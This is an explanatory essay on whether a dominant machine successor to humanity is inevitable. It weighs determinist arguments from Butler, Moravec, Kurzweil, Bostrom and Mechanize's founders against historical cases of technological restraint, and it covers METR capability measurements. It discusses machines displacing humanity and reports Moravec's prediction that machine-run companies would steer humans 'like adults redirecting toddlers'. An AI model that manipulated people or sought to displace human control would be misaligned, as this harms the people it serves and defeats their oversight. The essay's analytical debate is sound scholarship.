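# Whether a superior machine species is inevitable, and whether moral argument can restrain technology

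## What the inevitability claim says

The inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that once people can build machines that surpass humans, someone will build them, others will use them, and the machines will take humanity's leading place, whatever anyone argues. Popular writing calls the result a superior machine species. A more exact term is *machine successor*, meaning a population of machines that surpasses humans, sustains itself and takes over humanity's leading place. This goes well beyond *superintelligence*, which means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence might always remain in a company's data centre, following the company's instructions.

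The claim belongs to a family of views called *technological determinism*, which hold that technology develops by its own logic, or under pressures that no one controls, and shapes society accordingly. Opponents answer that people choose which technologies to pursue and have sometimes chosen not to pursue one. The two sides disagree partly over facts and partly because "inevitable" can mean several different things.

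### From Butler to the "inevitability thesis"

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor of The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life with the lever as its common ancestor. Butler asked what would succeed humans as the rulers of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought people would do this out of self-interest, because they want better machines, spend their lives improving them, and depend on them a little more each day. Humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well fed and on the whole kindly treated. Butler thought this outcome was "simply a question of time".

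Yet Butler's letter then demands the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines a country that did so. *The Kingdom of Machines*, an essay on the novel from Utopia or Dystopia, recounts that the Erewhonians smashed their machines or put them in museums because a book had convinced them of the danger.

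A hundred and thirty years after the letter, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted dates for the succession in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected robots with the computing power of a reptile's brain between 2000 and 2010, mammal-class robots in the 2010s, primate-class in the 2020s and human-class in the 2030s. The human-class robots would design their own successors. Moravec thought humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor", and he welcomed this.

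The belief that a machine successor is inevitable is one case of a more general assumption, which the media scholar Daniel Chandler described in *Technological or Media Determinism* (1995) as the assumption that technological developments, "once under way, are unstoppable". Reference works have since attributed to Chandler the "inevitability thesis", the claim that once a culture has a technology, further development of that technology must follow. This attribution can mislead, because Chandler was criticizing the thesis. He objected that people do not always develop what is technically possible, and sometimes reject what they have developed.

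### Four links

For a machine successor to arrive, four things have to happen in order.

1. The machine is feasible.
2. Someone builds it.
3. People put it to use, widely enough to matter.
4. The machines become self-sustaining and dominant.

A *capability* is the knowledge and means to make or do something, whether or not anyone has done it. A capability's existence establishes only the first link. A country with reactors, engineers and uranium may have the capability to make a nuclear weapon without having one. People often use "the capability exists" more loosely to mean that a laboratory has a working machine, which would establish the first two links. Neither sense establishes use or dominance. A laboratory can keep its machine locked up, and a machine can be used everywhere, as cars are, without sustaining itself.

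Doubt about any link in the chain lowers the chance of the whole. Suppose someone gives each of the four links a 90 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier links hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. That is frightening if one dislikes the outcome, but it is far from inevitable. The outcome is inevitable only if every step is certain given the ones before it.

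Writers in the determinist tradition tend to treat several steps of the argument as one. Chandler quotes the French anthropologist Jacques Soustelle on the atomic bomb: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Chandler distinguishes three versions of the doctrine behind such remarks, the *technological imperative*. The first is that if people can do a thing, they ought to do it. The second is that they must do it to keep some larger system running, and the third is that they inevitably will do it in time. These versions need quite different support. The first is a moral claim, and someone can reject it on moral grounds. The second holds only for people who already depend on the system, and only the third is a prediction.

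The best evidence for the prediction, in Chandler's account, is simultaneous invention. Inventors in distant places have often come up with the same device at about the same time, so removing any one of them would have changed little. This supports the claim that feasible technologies get built. But the sample is skewed because it consists of things that several people wanted and went on to make. A device that several people thought of and all dropped would rarely appear in it. Simultaneous invention also has no bearing on whether a machine species would become dominant.

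### What "species" and "superior" can mean for machines

Biologists usually define a species as a population whose members breed with one another, and machines do not breed. An AI model is a large file of numbers that a computer can copy exactly. Its developers make the next version by training or redesigning it, borrowing from any other model they know about. AI models therefore have no clear family tree and no boundary like the one between cats and dogs.

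Butler argued in *Erewhon* that machines have a reproductive system even though they need humans to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs bees to carry its pollen. The argument proves too much, because pocket watches would have a reproductive system too. The fourth link depends on whether humans can stop helping machines reproduce. In the 1863 letter, Butler conceded that machines were "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species". The same is true of AI now, because people build the power stations, make the chips and replace the broken parts. So "species" is useful here only if it means a population that persists, changes and renews itself without needing human consent. By that definition, a single brilliant machine is not a species, and neither are a million copies of it if their owners can switch them off.

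"Superior" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either better at tasks or dominant. Moravec's own example from 1993 was chess. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played among the world's top hundred players, but someone had to type in the opponent's moves, and the only robotic device then available for moving the pieces was unreliable.

Moravec also separated the two meanings, on a far larger scale. In the essay's account of the middle of this century, machines vastly cleverer than people run all of industry, yet human voters write the tax laws and live off the proceeds. The machines have no vote, and their designers have built them to enjoy serving. Anyone who wants to grow beyond human limits must give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth. This is superiority without displacement, at least for a while and on this planet. The arrangement might not be secure, because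 Moravec also expected the machine-run companies to study human psychology and steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", and people have only limited control if they keep the vote while something else shapes what they want.

### Whatever people choose, or only if they carry on

*Strong inevitability* is the claim that a technology will be built whatever people choose. *Conditional inevitability* is the claim that it will be built if research and competition continue as they are. The conditional claim is like saying that a glass will break if you let go of it, which gives you a reason to hold on.

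Both kinds of claim turn up in the AI debate, often in the same author. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. It places the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge among the strong transformationalists. In 1983 Vinge declared the *singularity* (the point at which accelerating technology takes events beyond human affairs as we know them) more certain than the process that would bring it about. Ten years later Vinge added a social mechanism, arguing that people have so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they will do anything to build them first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further, arguing that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but its successor grows faster, so overall progress stays exponential. On this argument, the singularity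 follows in the mid-2040s as humanity's "destiny".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version is more modest and close to conditional inevitability. He claims that humanity will reach a "posthuman" condition if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed. The strong claim also requires that nobody can interrupt the trends, which Vinge tries to establish with his point about competition.

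Fisher and Severini's larger thesis is that this disagreement is more about the history of technology than about the machines. Their best example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis thinks that growth under competition always flattens into an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how long the flattening takes. Early on, a curve that will flatten soon looks the same as one that won't, so the choice between them depends on a belief about how history goes. Neither belief guarantees a correct forecast. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but the American figure is now near 92. The thesis is persuasive for forecasts that span decades, but since January 2025 it has been somewhat less persuasive for forecasts of the next year or two, because researchers now have measurements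 to argue over.

Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation pushes companies and states to race for the first-mover advantage. Chandler made a similar point thirty years earlier, arguing that people who think technology is beyond control do not try to control it, which helps make the belief true. If they are right, the strong claim that the outcome will arrive whatever people choose is doubtful, because the outcome depends on how many people believe in it.

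Inevitability claims also differ in timing. A claim that a technology will arrive eventually has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it. Chandler's example of a possible technology that people had declined to pursue was alternative energy, which was reasonable in 1995 but looks odd now that wind farms and solar panels are widespread. A determinist will say that it was only a matter of time, but thirty years is a long time if the question is whether a generation gets to prepare. A claim that a technology will arrive soon is bolder and can be tested. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a conditional claim of this kind in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that an AI system able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI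 in 2027*, is equally alarmed about the pace but writes that the laboratories could choose to stop, or that others could stop them.

The words "in this form" add a prediction about what kind of machine will arrive. Moravec expected general-purpose robots in factories and some homes by 2010, with reasoning of human breadth to follow in the 2030s. The robots did not arrive on time, and the strongest AI of 2026 runs in data centres and has no body. Someone can correctly predict that superior machines will arrive but be wrong about their form, which may determine whether humans keep control of them.

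### Restraint and argument

*Restraint* is a decision, temporary or permanent, not to develop, or not to use, a technology that people think feasible. A person can consistently believe that restraint is possible and that philosophical or moral argument cannot bring it about.

Since 2022 the United States has limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly on grounds of military advantage. These chips are a *chokepoint*, a scarce input through which a technology can be limited. If the controls have slowed Chinese AI, then outsiders can restrain a technology without persuading the engineers developing it that their work is wrong. In the novel *Erewhon*, by contrast, argument alone restrains technology. Real cases may well be mixed, since an argument can persuade voters or officials to restrict a technology through laws or export licences. When an appeal to conscience fails, people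 often wrongly conclude that nothing could have worked.

### How capable AI is in December 2026

The most widely cited measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main measure is the *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers record how long skilled humans need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the model's chance of success is 50 per cent. It therefore measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

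In March 2025, the longest tasks that the best AI models could manage took a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models in November 2026. Drawing on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new, longer tasks are mostly estimates.

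Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so nobody can say much about how fast they are improving.

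AI has also begun to speed up AI research, the step that forecasters watch most closely. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

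In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) thinks such charts overstate what AI can do. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published on research work inside their own companies. At a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the real horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. These gaps amount to only about five doublings, so if real-world horizons grew at the pace on METR's chart, they would trail it by about a year and a half. Naam reports that OpenAI's grew more slowly than that between June and October, so the lag may be longer.

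The dispute is over the word "soon". In the four-link chain, these results strengthen the case that superintelligence is feasible and show that companies are already building and using its forerunners. They do not support the fourth link, because a model that finishes a week of programming in an afternoon still depends on others for its electricity.

### The main positions

- Strong determinists such as Vinge and Kurzweil hold that the machines are coming whatever anyone decides.
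- Others, among them the start-up Mechanize, rest the case on competition and profit: whoever abstains, someone else will build.
- Defenders of restraint hold that societies have left feasible and tempting technologies unbuilt, and can do so again.
- Some of them give moral argument a large part in this, while others credit cost, fear, law and chokepoints.
- Moravec and like-minded writers hold that a machine successor would be a good thing, so that there is little reason to prevent it.
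- Skeptics doubt that machines of this kind are feasible, or that anyone can forecast them over decades.
- And some hold that even a certain outcome would not excuse the people who bring it about.

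## The case that what can be built will be built and used

The boldest recent statement of the determinist case is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job. They claim that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain who can choose a course. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only slightly delay the water's arrival at the valley floor.

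They predict AI agents that fully replace human workers, which is a weaker claim than predicting a machine successor to humanity. If they are right, the first three links of the chain hold (someone can build the machines, someone does, and people use them widely). The prediction also bears on the fourth link, because machines that could do every job could run the power stations and chip factories that AI still needs people to run.

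The founders of Mechanize have a commercial interest in the automation they predict. Their company makes simulated workplaces in which AI laboratories train their models, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. At its launch, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year and described the potential market as "absurdly large". Their essay on the future ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Their commercial interest is a reason to check whether they chose examples that suit their argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

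### Inventions that arrive on time

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could make a telescope, and to generate electricity before they could make electric light. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the "tech tree" and hold that people discover it rather than design it.

Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, a method smelters still use. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February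 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenues that enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made the point more generally in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Some of the key ideas behind neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, Dafoe argued, someone is likely to make the breakthrough, so it cannot come much later either.

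If Hall had died in 1885, the world would have had cheap aluminium almost as soon. The example shows much less about whether people can refuse a technology, because Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium and nobody was trying to stop them. A second inventor can make up for the loss of the first, but a law, a shortage or a change of opinion can affect every inventor at once.

Some critics doubt that even the timing of AI was fixed. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply named after Calvin's doctrine of predestination, lists choices that sped it up. Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, although this was not the most profitable way to use it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, funded by donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. Drago thinks such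 choices brought general AI decades closer. A determinist will say that someone else would have made similar choices within a few years, once chips were cheap enough. Nobody can test this. But even a few years, which hardly matter in the history of aluminium, could matter a great deal to a government trying to write rules for AI.

The founders also cite convergence as evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, a concept of zero, tax-collecting bureaucracies and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to biology, where vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved very similar eyes.

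They also list the wheel among the things that distant civilizations developed on their own, but it is a poor example. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas. Other technologies appeared and then vanished. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

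Drago argues that pointing to the wheels in Mexico City today reduces the claim to "every technology will spread eventually", which no evidence could refute. The Spanish brought the cart to Mexico after conquering it, so its arrival there is poor evidence for independent convergence, though it does suggest that societies with useful technology sometimes overrun societies without it.

### Where bans fail

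Barnett and colleagues argue that people's willingness to do without a technology is only really tested when it has no good substitute. Americans largely stopped building nuclear power stations, but Barnett and colleagues consider that an easy choice, because coal, oil, gas and dams could supply energy at a similar price. They propose nuclear weapons as a better test. These are so much more powerful than conventional weapons that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

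Barnett and colleagues describe three other failed attempts to restrain a technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but did not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but cannot forgo it.

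They think AI is a strong example of such a technology, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that abstained would soon fall far behind. They also think tools that assist workers will lose out to machines that replace them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

The three historical examples are weaker than they look because they bear on the third link, use, and hardly at all on whether someone must build a thing. In each, officials were trying to control something people were already using. The monarchies wanted to control what printers printed, and did not try to rid Europe of presses. Encryption is also unusually hard to contain because anyone can copy it for free. The most advanced AI models can be copied too, but training one takes a very large number of scarce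 chips.

Drago's main complaint is that determinists can decide whether a technology's advantage was decisive after seeing whether anyone built it. If a society gives the technology up, they can simply say the advantage was not decisive. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they set aside human cloning because any competitive benefit would take decades or longer to arrive. The rule that decisive technologies get built becomes testable if people judge the advantage beforehand, for example from what generals and investors wrote before the technology existed. By that standard, the governments that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes count against the rule, since nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does.

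Fossil fuels also had no good substitute for a long time. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power for years before either could compete on price, and now both can. Drago takes this as proof that people can steer technology. It also fits the founders' rule in a way, because a substitute appeared before people began to move away from coal. But people created that substitute deliberately, so the lack of a substitute for a technology today shows only what people would give up by restraining it now.

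For AI, Drago hopes the substitute will be systems that make workers more productive, bought by people desperate to keep their jobs. These systems would have to arrive while those people still have wages to spend. Drago also counts on the scarcity of top researchers, one of whom reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. If a few hundred people are that hard to replace, their choices matter, though they will matter less if AI takes over more of the research.

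### A conjecture with a condition

Nick Bostrom put the general claim more carefully than Mechanize's founders did. His *technological completion conjecture*, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

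This inevitability is conditional, but the condition is only that research in general continues, not research on the particular technology. If every government banned work on some device and honoured the ban for a century while the rest of science carried on, instruments would improve, computing would get cheaper, and neighbouring fields would solve most of the problems that once made the device difficult. Bostrom suggests that eventually even a tiny effort would be enough to build it. Someone might also reach the same capability by a route that nobody thought to ban. On this view, a society that wants to avoid a technology for good has to keep watching for it, and this gets harder over time.

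Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. The second possibility is permanent restraint. The conjecture assumes this won't happen, which is what determinists and their opponents disagree about. Bostrom offers it only as a conjecture and says that one could find the underlying idea plausible while looking for exceptions.

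The conjecture also has limits that people tend to forget when they cite it. It gives no date, and it concerns basic capabilities, such as the ability to fly, rather than any particular machine. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture therefore reaches at most the second of the four links. An argument that what is built will be widely used also needs some force that pushes societies to use what they have.

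### Competition as the force

When Dafoe was a graduate student, many scholars of technology used "technological determinism" mainly as an insult. These scholars, known as social constructivists, were reacting against earlier writers such as Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, who wrote about technology as though it had a will of its own. They studied the records of how particular devices came about and found that people had argued, guessed and changed their minds, and that the technology had not dictated what they did.

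In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe argued that the label covers several different claims, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Dafoe went through the main ones:

- *Technological politics* is the idea that people pursue political aims through design. Planners in Paris laid out straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly.
- *Technological momentum* means that a system is hard to abandon once people have sunk money into it. American cities that spread out for the car are now difficult to walk in.
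- *Unintended consequences* can pile up so fast that nobody is steering, and history drifts.
- The most ambitious claims concern long trends, such as the growth in the energy that civilizations use, which persist whatever individuals intend.

Only the last of these comes close to inevitability. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study short periods in detail tend to become constructivists, while those who study centuries tend to become determinists. Each group may be right about the timescale it studies. Dafoe compares them to scientists who study water. Some have shown that wind makes ripples and others that stones make splashes, and neither group believes a colleague who says that the water rises when the Moon is overhead. The colleague is right about the tides but still has to explain how the Moon causes them.

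Dafoe's mechanism, *military-economic adaptationism*, works rather like natural selection among societies. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology at first, but one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. That group then puts pressure on its neighbours, who must adopt the technology too or lose land, trade and resources to those who have. After enough rounds, the societies that remain are mostly the ones that adopted it, even if none of them wanted to live that way. An old saying against determinism is that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

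Wars are rare, so the pressure has to work mostly through fear of defeat. Dafoe uses the example of aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes. Governments can likewise imagine losing a war and adopt a technology before anyone attacks. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test because, as Dafoe admits, a country that adopts a weapon from fear of its neighbours looks much like one that adopts it from an ideology of national greatness.

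Japan is the best example, because the pressure there came late and all at once. In Dafoe's telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had more or less forgotten the technology. This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, showed what their cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and Japan was sending people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry.

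Japan's restraint eventually ended, as determinists can point out, but it lasted two hundred years. Japan could hold out because it was an island, and a country on the Asian steppe could not have done the same. Its restraint also ended only because another country had not shown any. Dafoe's mechanism requires an outsider who has already built the technology. If every capable country abstained, no Perry would arrive, and the theory does not predict how long the abstention would last. It does predict that each country would have a reason to cheat and to fear that the others were cheating.

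The argument has two further limits when applied to machines that surpass humans. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, which weakens the selection pressure, though politicians still respond strongly to warnings that a rival is getting ahead. Competition also favours what helps the adopter, and a society gains nothing lasting from machines that later displace it. It could still drive societies to build such machines if the advantages came before the danger, or if leaders did not believe in the danger. Dafoe's original scheme allowed for something like this. It placed the environment above military and economic selection, and the environment can destroy a civilization that has beaten all its rivals.

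Some people building AI describe their own position in similar terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz took the essay to mean that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than its warnings. Remedies make sense only if people can still change the outcome, even if the passage itself is inevitable.

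### Two centuries of competition and adoption

If Dafoe is right, technologies should spread faster when states have more to fear from each other. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), tested this on twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They reason that a new technology threatens established businesses, which lobby the government to obstruct it. Fear of rival states gives the government a reason to overrule these businesses when it could otherwise give in to them.

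They expect rivalry to be fiercest when power is spread evenly among states, so they measure how concentrated it is. If there are *n* states and state *i* holds a share *sᵢ* of the world's power resources (an average over six items, including population, steel, energy and military spending), then

concentration = √[(Σ*sᵢ*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

This is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. In practice it has varied between about 0.22 and 0.42.

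At the average level of concentration, the use of a new technology per person grew by 4.26 per cent a year, a rate at which use doubles in about 16 years. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, use grew by 5.6 per cent a year, doubling in about 12 years. The model is linear, so it implies growth of roughly 2.9 per cent a year when concentration is one standard deviation higher, with use doubling in about 24 years. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but the reverse was not true.

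Milner and Solstad trace the mechanism in Sweden, where members of parliament had rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away, parliament agreed to build. Supporters compared railways to fortifications. Swedish politicians already knew that railways had military uses, but defence had become urgent. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railways.

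This is good evidence that competition speeds up the use of technology, but it gives less support to inevitability. The study is about adoption, and for these twenty technologies Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention. The sample also leaves out any technology that everyone dropped. And although the effect is large on average, the main model accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences in growth across countries, technologies and years.

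Competition may also advance a technology only under particular conditions. Armies all over Eurasia used gunpowder with skill, but by the 1700s Europeans dominated the technology. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that competition alone cannot explain this. He argues that political incentives and military conditions also had to reward rulers for improving their guns, and that armies learned by using them.

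Milner and Solstad's theory also contains an argument for restraint. When a few states hold most of the power, they can cooperate to keep a technology from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology during the Cold War. Milner and Solstad think this matters most for cutting-edge technology, such as that behind the machines that make computer chips. Advanced AI depends on those machines. If only a few countries can make them, AI may resemble Cold War nuclear technology more than tractors, at least until other countries catch up.

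### How the chances add up

A simpler argument for inevitability needs no theory of history. Many companies and governments could build a given technology, each has some chance of doing so every year, and only one has to build it for the technology to exist.

Suppose that ten actors each have a 5 per cent chance of building it in any year, independently of one another. The chance that a given actor abstains for a year is 0.95, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. So there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them builds within a year. Over ten years the chance is more than 99 per cent. In general, for *n* actors with a yearly chance *p*, the chance that someone builds within *t* years is

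1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

With two such actors, the chance that at least one builds the technology is about 10 per cent in one year and 64 per cent in ten. Cutting the number of capable actors from ten to two therefore makes the technology much less likely to be built within a decade, but if the yearly chance never falls, even one actor will eventually build it.

Determinists have a strong point. To keep the ten actors' combined chance below 10 per cent for a decade, each actor's yearly chance would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Persuading most of them, or making all of them somewhat more cautious, would not be nearly enough.

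But the result depends on the assumptions that the chance stays the same from year to year and that the actors are independent. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

| Assumption | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent actors, 5% each per year | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| Two independent actors, 5% each per year | 10% | 64% | 100% |
| Ten actors who all build or all abstain together, 5% per year | 5% | 40% | 100% |
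| Ten independent actors, but a 30% chance that a shared limit stops them all for good | 28% | 70% | 70% |
| A single yearly chance of 10% that halves every year | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| A single yearly chance that falls slowly (1/10, then 1/11, then 1/12 and so on) | 10% | 53% | 100% |

If the yearly chance that someone builds a technology starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 19 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the first few years, so waiting a thousand years adds almost nothing. This might describe a technology that loses its backers while laws and habits form against it. Time makes a technology inevitable only if the yearly chance lasts. The last row of the table shows that even a falling chance can add up to certainty if it falls slowly enough, though this can take a very long time.

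Bostrom's point about neighbouring fields suggests the risk could even rise. If the yearly chance that someone builds a technology starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year as the necessary tools get cheaper, it is more likely than not that someone will have built it by the end of the sixth year. AI currently looks more like this than like a case where the yearly chance fades, since companies are spending more on it and models are improving quickly. That could change, but only if someone acts to change it.

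The argument is also weak because it assumes that the decisions to build are independent. Laboratories that buy the same advanced chips from the same few suppliers are not independent, because a shortage or an export ban affects all of them. States that have signed an agreement and can check on each other are not independent either. The row with the shared limit assumes a 30 per cent chance that the limit holds, a figure invented for illustration. A thousand more laboratories would not push the total in that row above 70 per cent, because none of them can build if the limit holds. Any common obstacle sets a ceiling in this way, whereas separate decisions to abstain prevent building only if every one of them holds.

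Dependence can also work against restraint. If one laboratory publishes a method, everyone's chance of building the technology goes up at once. The 5 per cent will also rise if each laboratory speeds up because it thinks a rival is close. All these figures concern only whether someone builds the technology once, which is the second of the four links.

### Small causes and large patterns

A different objection is that small events change history too often for anyone to call its course fixed. On 26 September 1983 Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Another officer might have reported an attack, and a nuclear war could have followed. A large enough war would have stopped technological development for a long time, perhaps permanently, and Bostrom's condition would then have failed.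 So at least one small cause could have changed the long-run pattern, not just its details.

Most small causes do not have such lasting effects. Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate how much early choices set the path of a technology, because some paths were cheaper and worked better. With more investment, electric cars might have succeeded a few years earlier, but batteries in the 1920s were not good enough for them to displace petrol cars. The larger system can also undo a change. After the devastation of the Second World War, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to roughly their pre-war course within about a decade. For any proposed turning point, we therefore have to ask whether the change would have lasted.

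Dafoe still thinks people should put effort where the system will not cancel it out, and one candidate is the order in which technologies arrive. Engineers could, in principle, have invented the seat belt before the car. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is known as *differential technological development*. Dafoe thinks it is important but hard, because someone has to spot two workable paths before the market does and foresee where each leads. Drago is more hopeful and cites the Apollo programme, in which the American government developed technologies long before ordinary economic incentives would have produced them.

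Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit anyone if the future is already written, and compares its founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The founders, however, claim only that the destination is fixed. They say people can still choose whether to hasten it, and they want it sooner because they expect medical cures and great wealth. Whether inevitability would excuse them for building the technology is a separate question.

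Mechanize's founders grant that the date of a technology's arrival can change, though, and many of their opponents care more about the date than about the final outcome. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of technological determinism but responds to the founders' image of the stream. Water does run downhill, but the world has lakes, clouds and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The route matters as well. In the writer's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, yet Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The writer does not want to halt AI in America alone and thinks that delaying self-driving cars will lead to more deaths. But a faster transition leaves less time to prepare, and the writer wants the founders to argue that the speed is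 worth the risk instead of presenting themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

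## The case that societies can leave a technology unbuilt

People who reject the inevitability claim rely mainly on history. Inventors, companies and governments have often left tempting technologies within their reach undeveloped, for decades or permanently. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has searched widely for such cases, and his *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes weapons, vehicles and computer networks that many people at the time thought inevitable but that governments or investors delayed or dropped.

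The project began with a long list of cases to be studied closely later. In online comments, Maas put the total at about 160 candidates and warned that many needed much more analysis. Maas also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons would transfer to advanced AI, but called these ratings subjective. Readers can learn from such a list that restraint happens and what brings it about, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the technologies that people wanted and went on to build.

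### Causes of restraint

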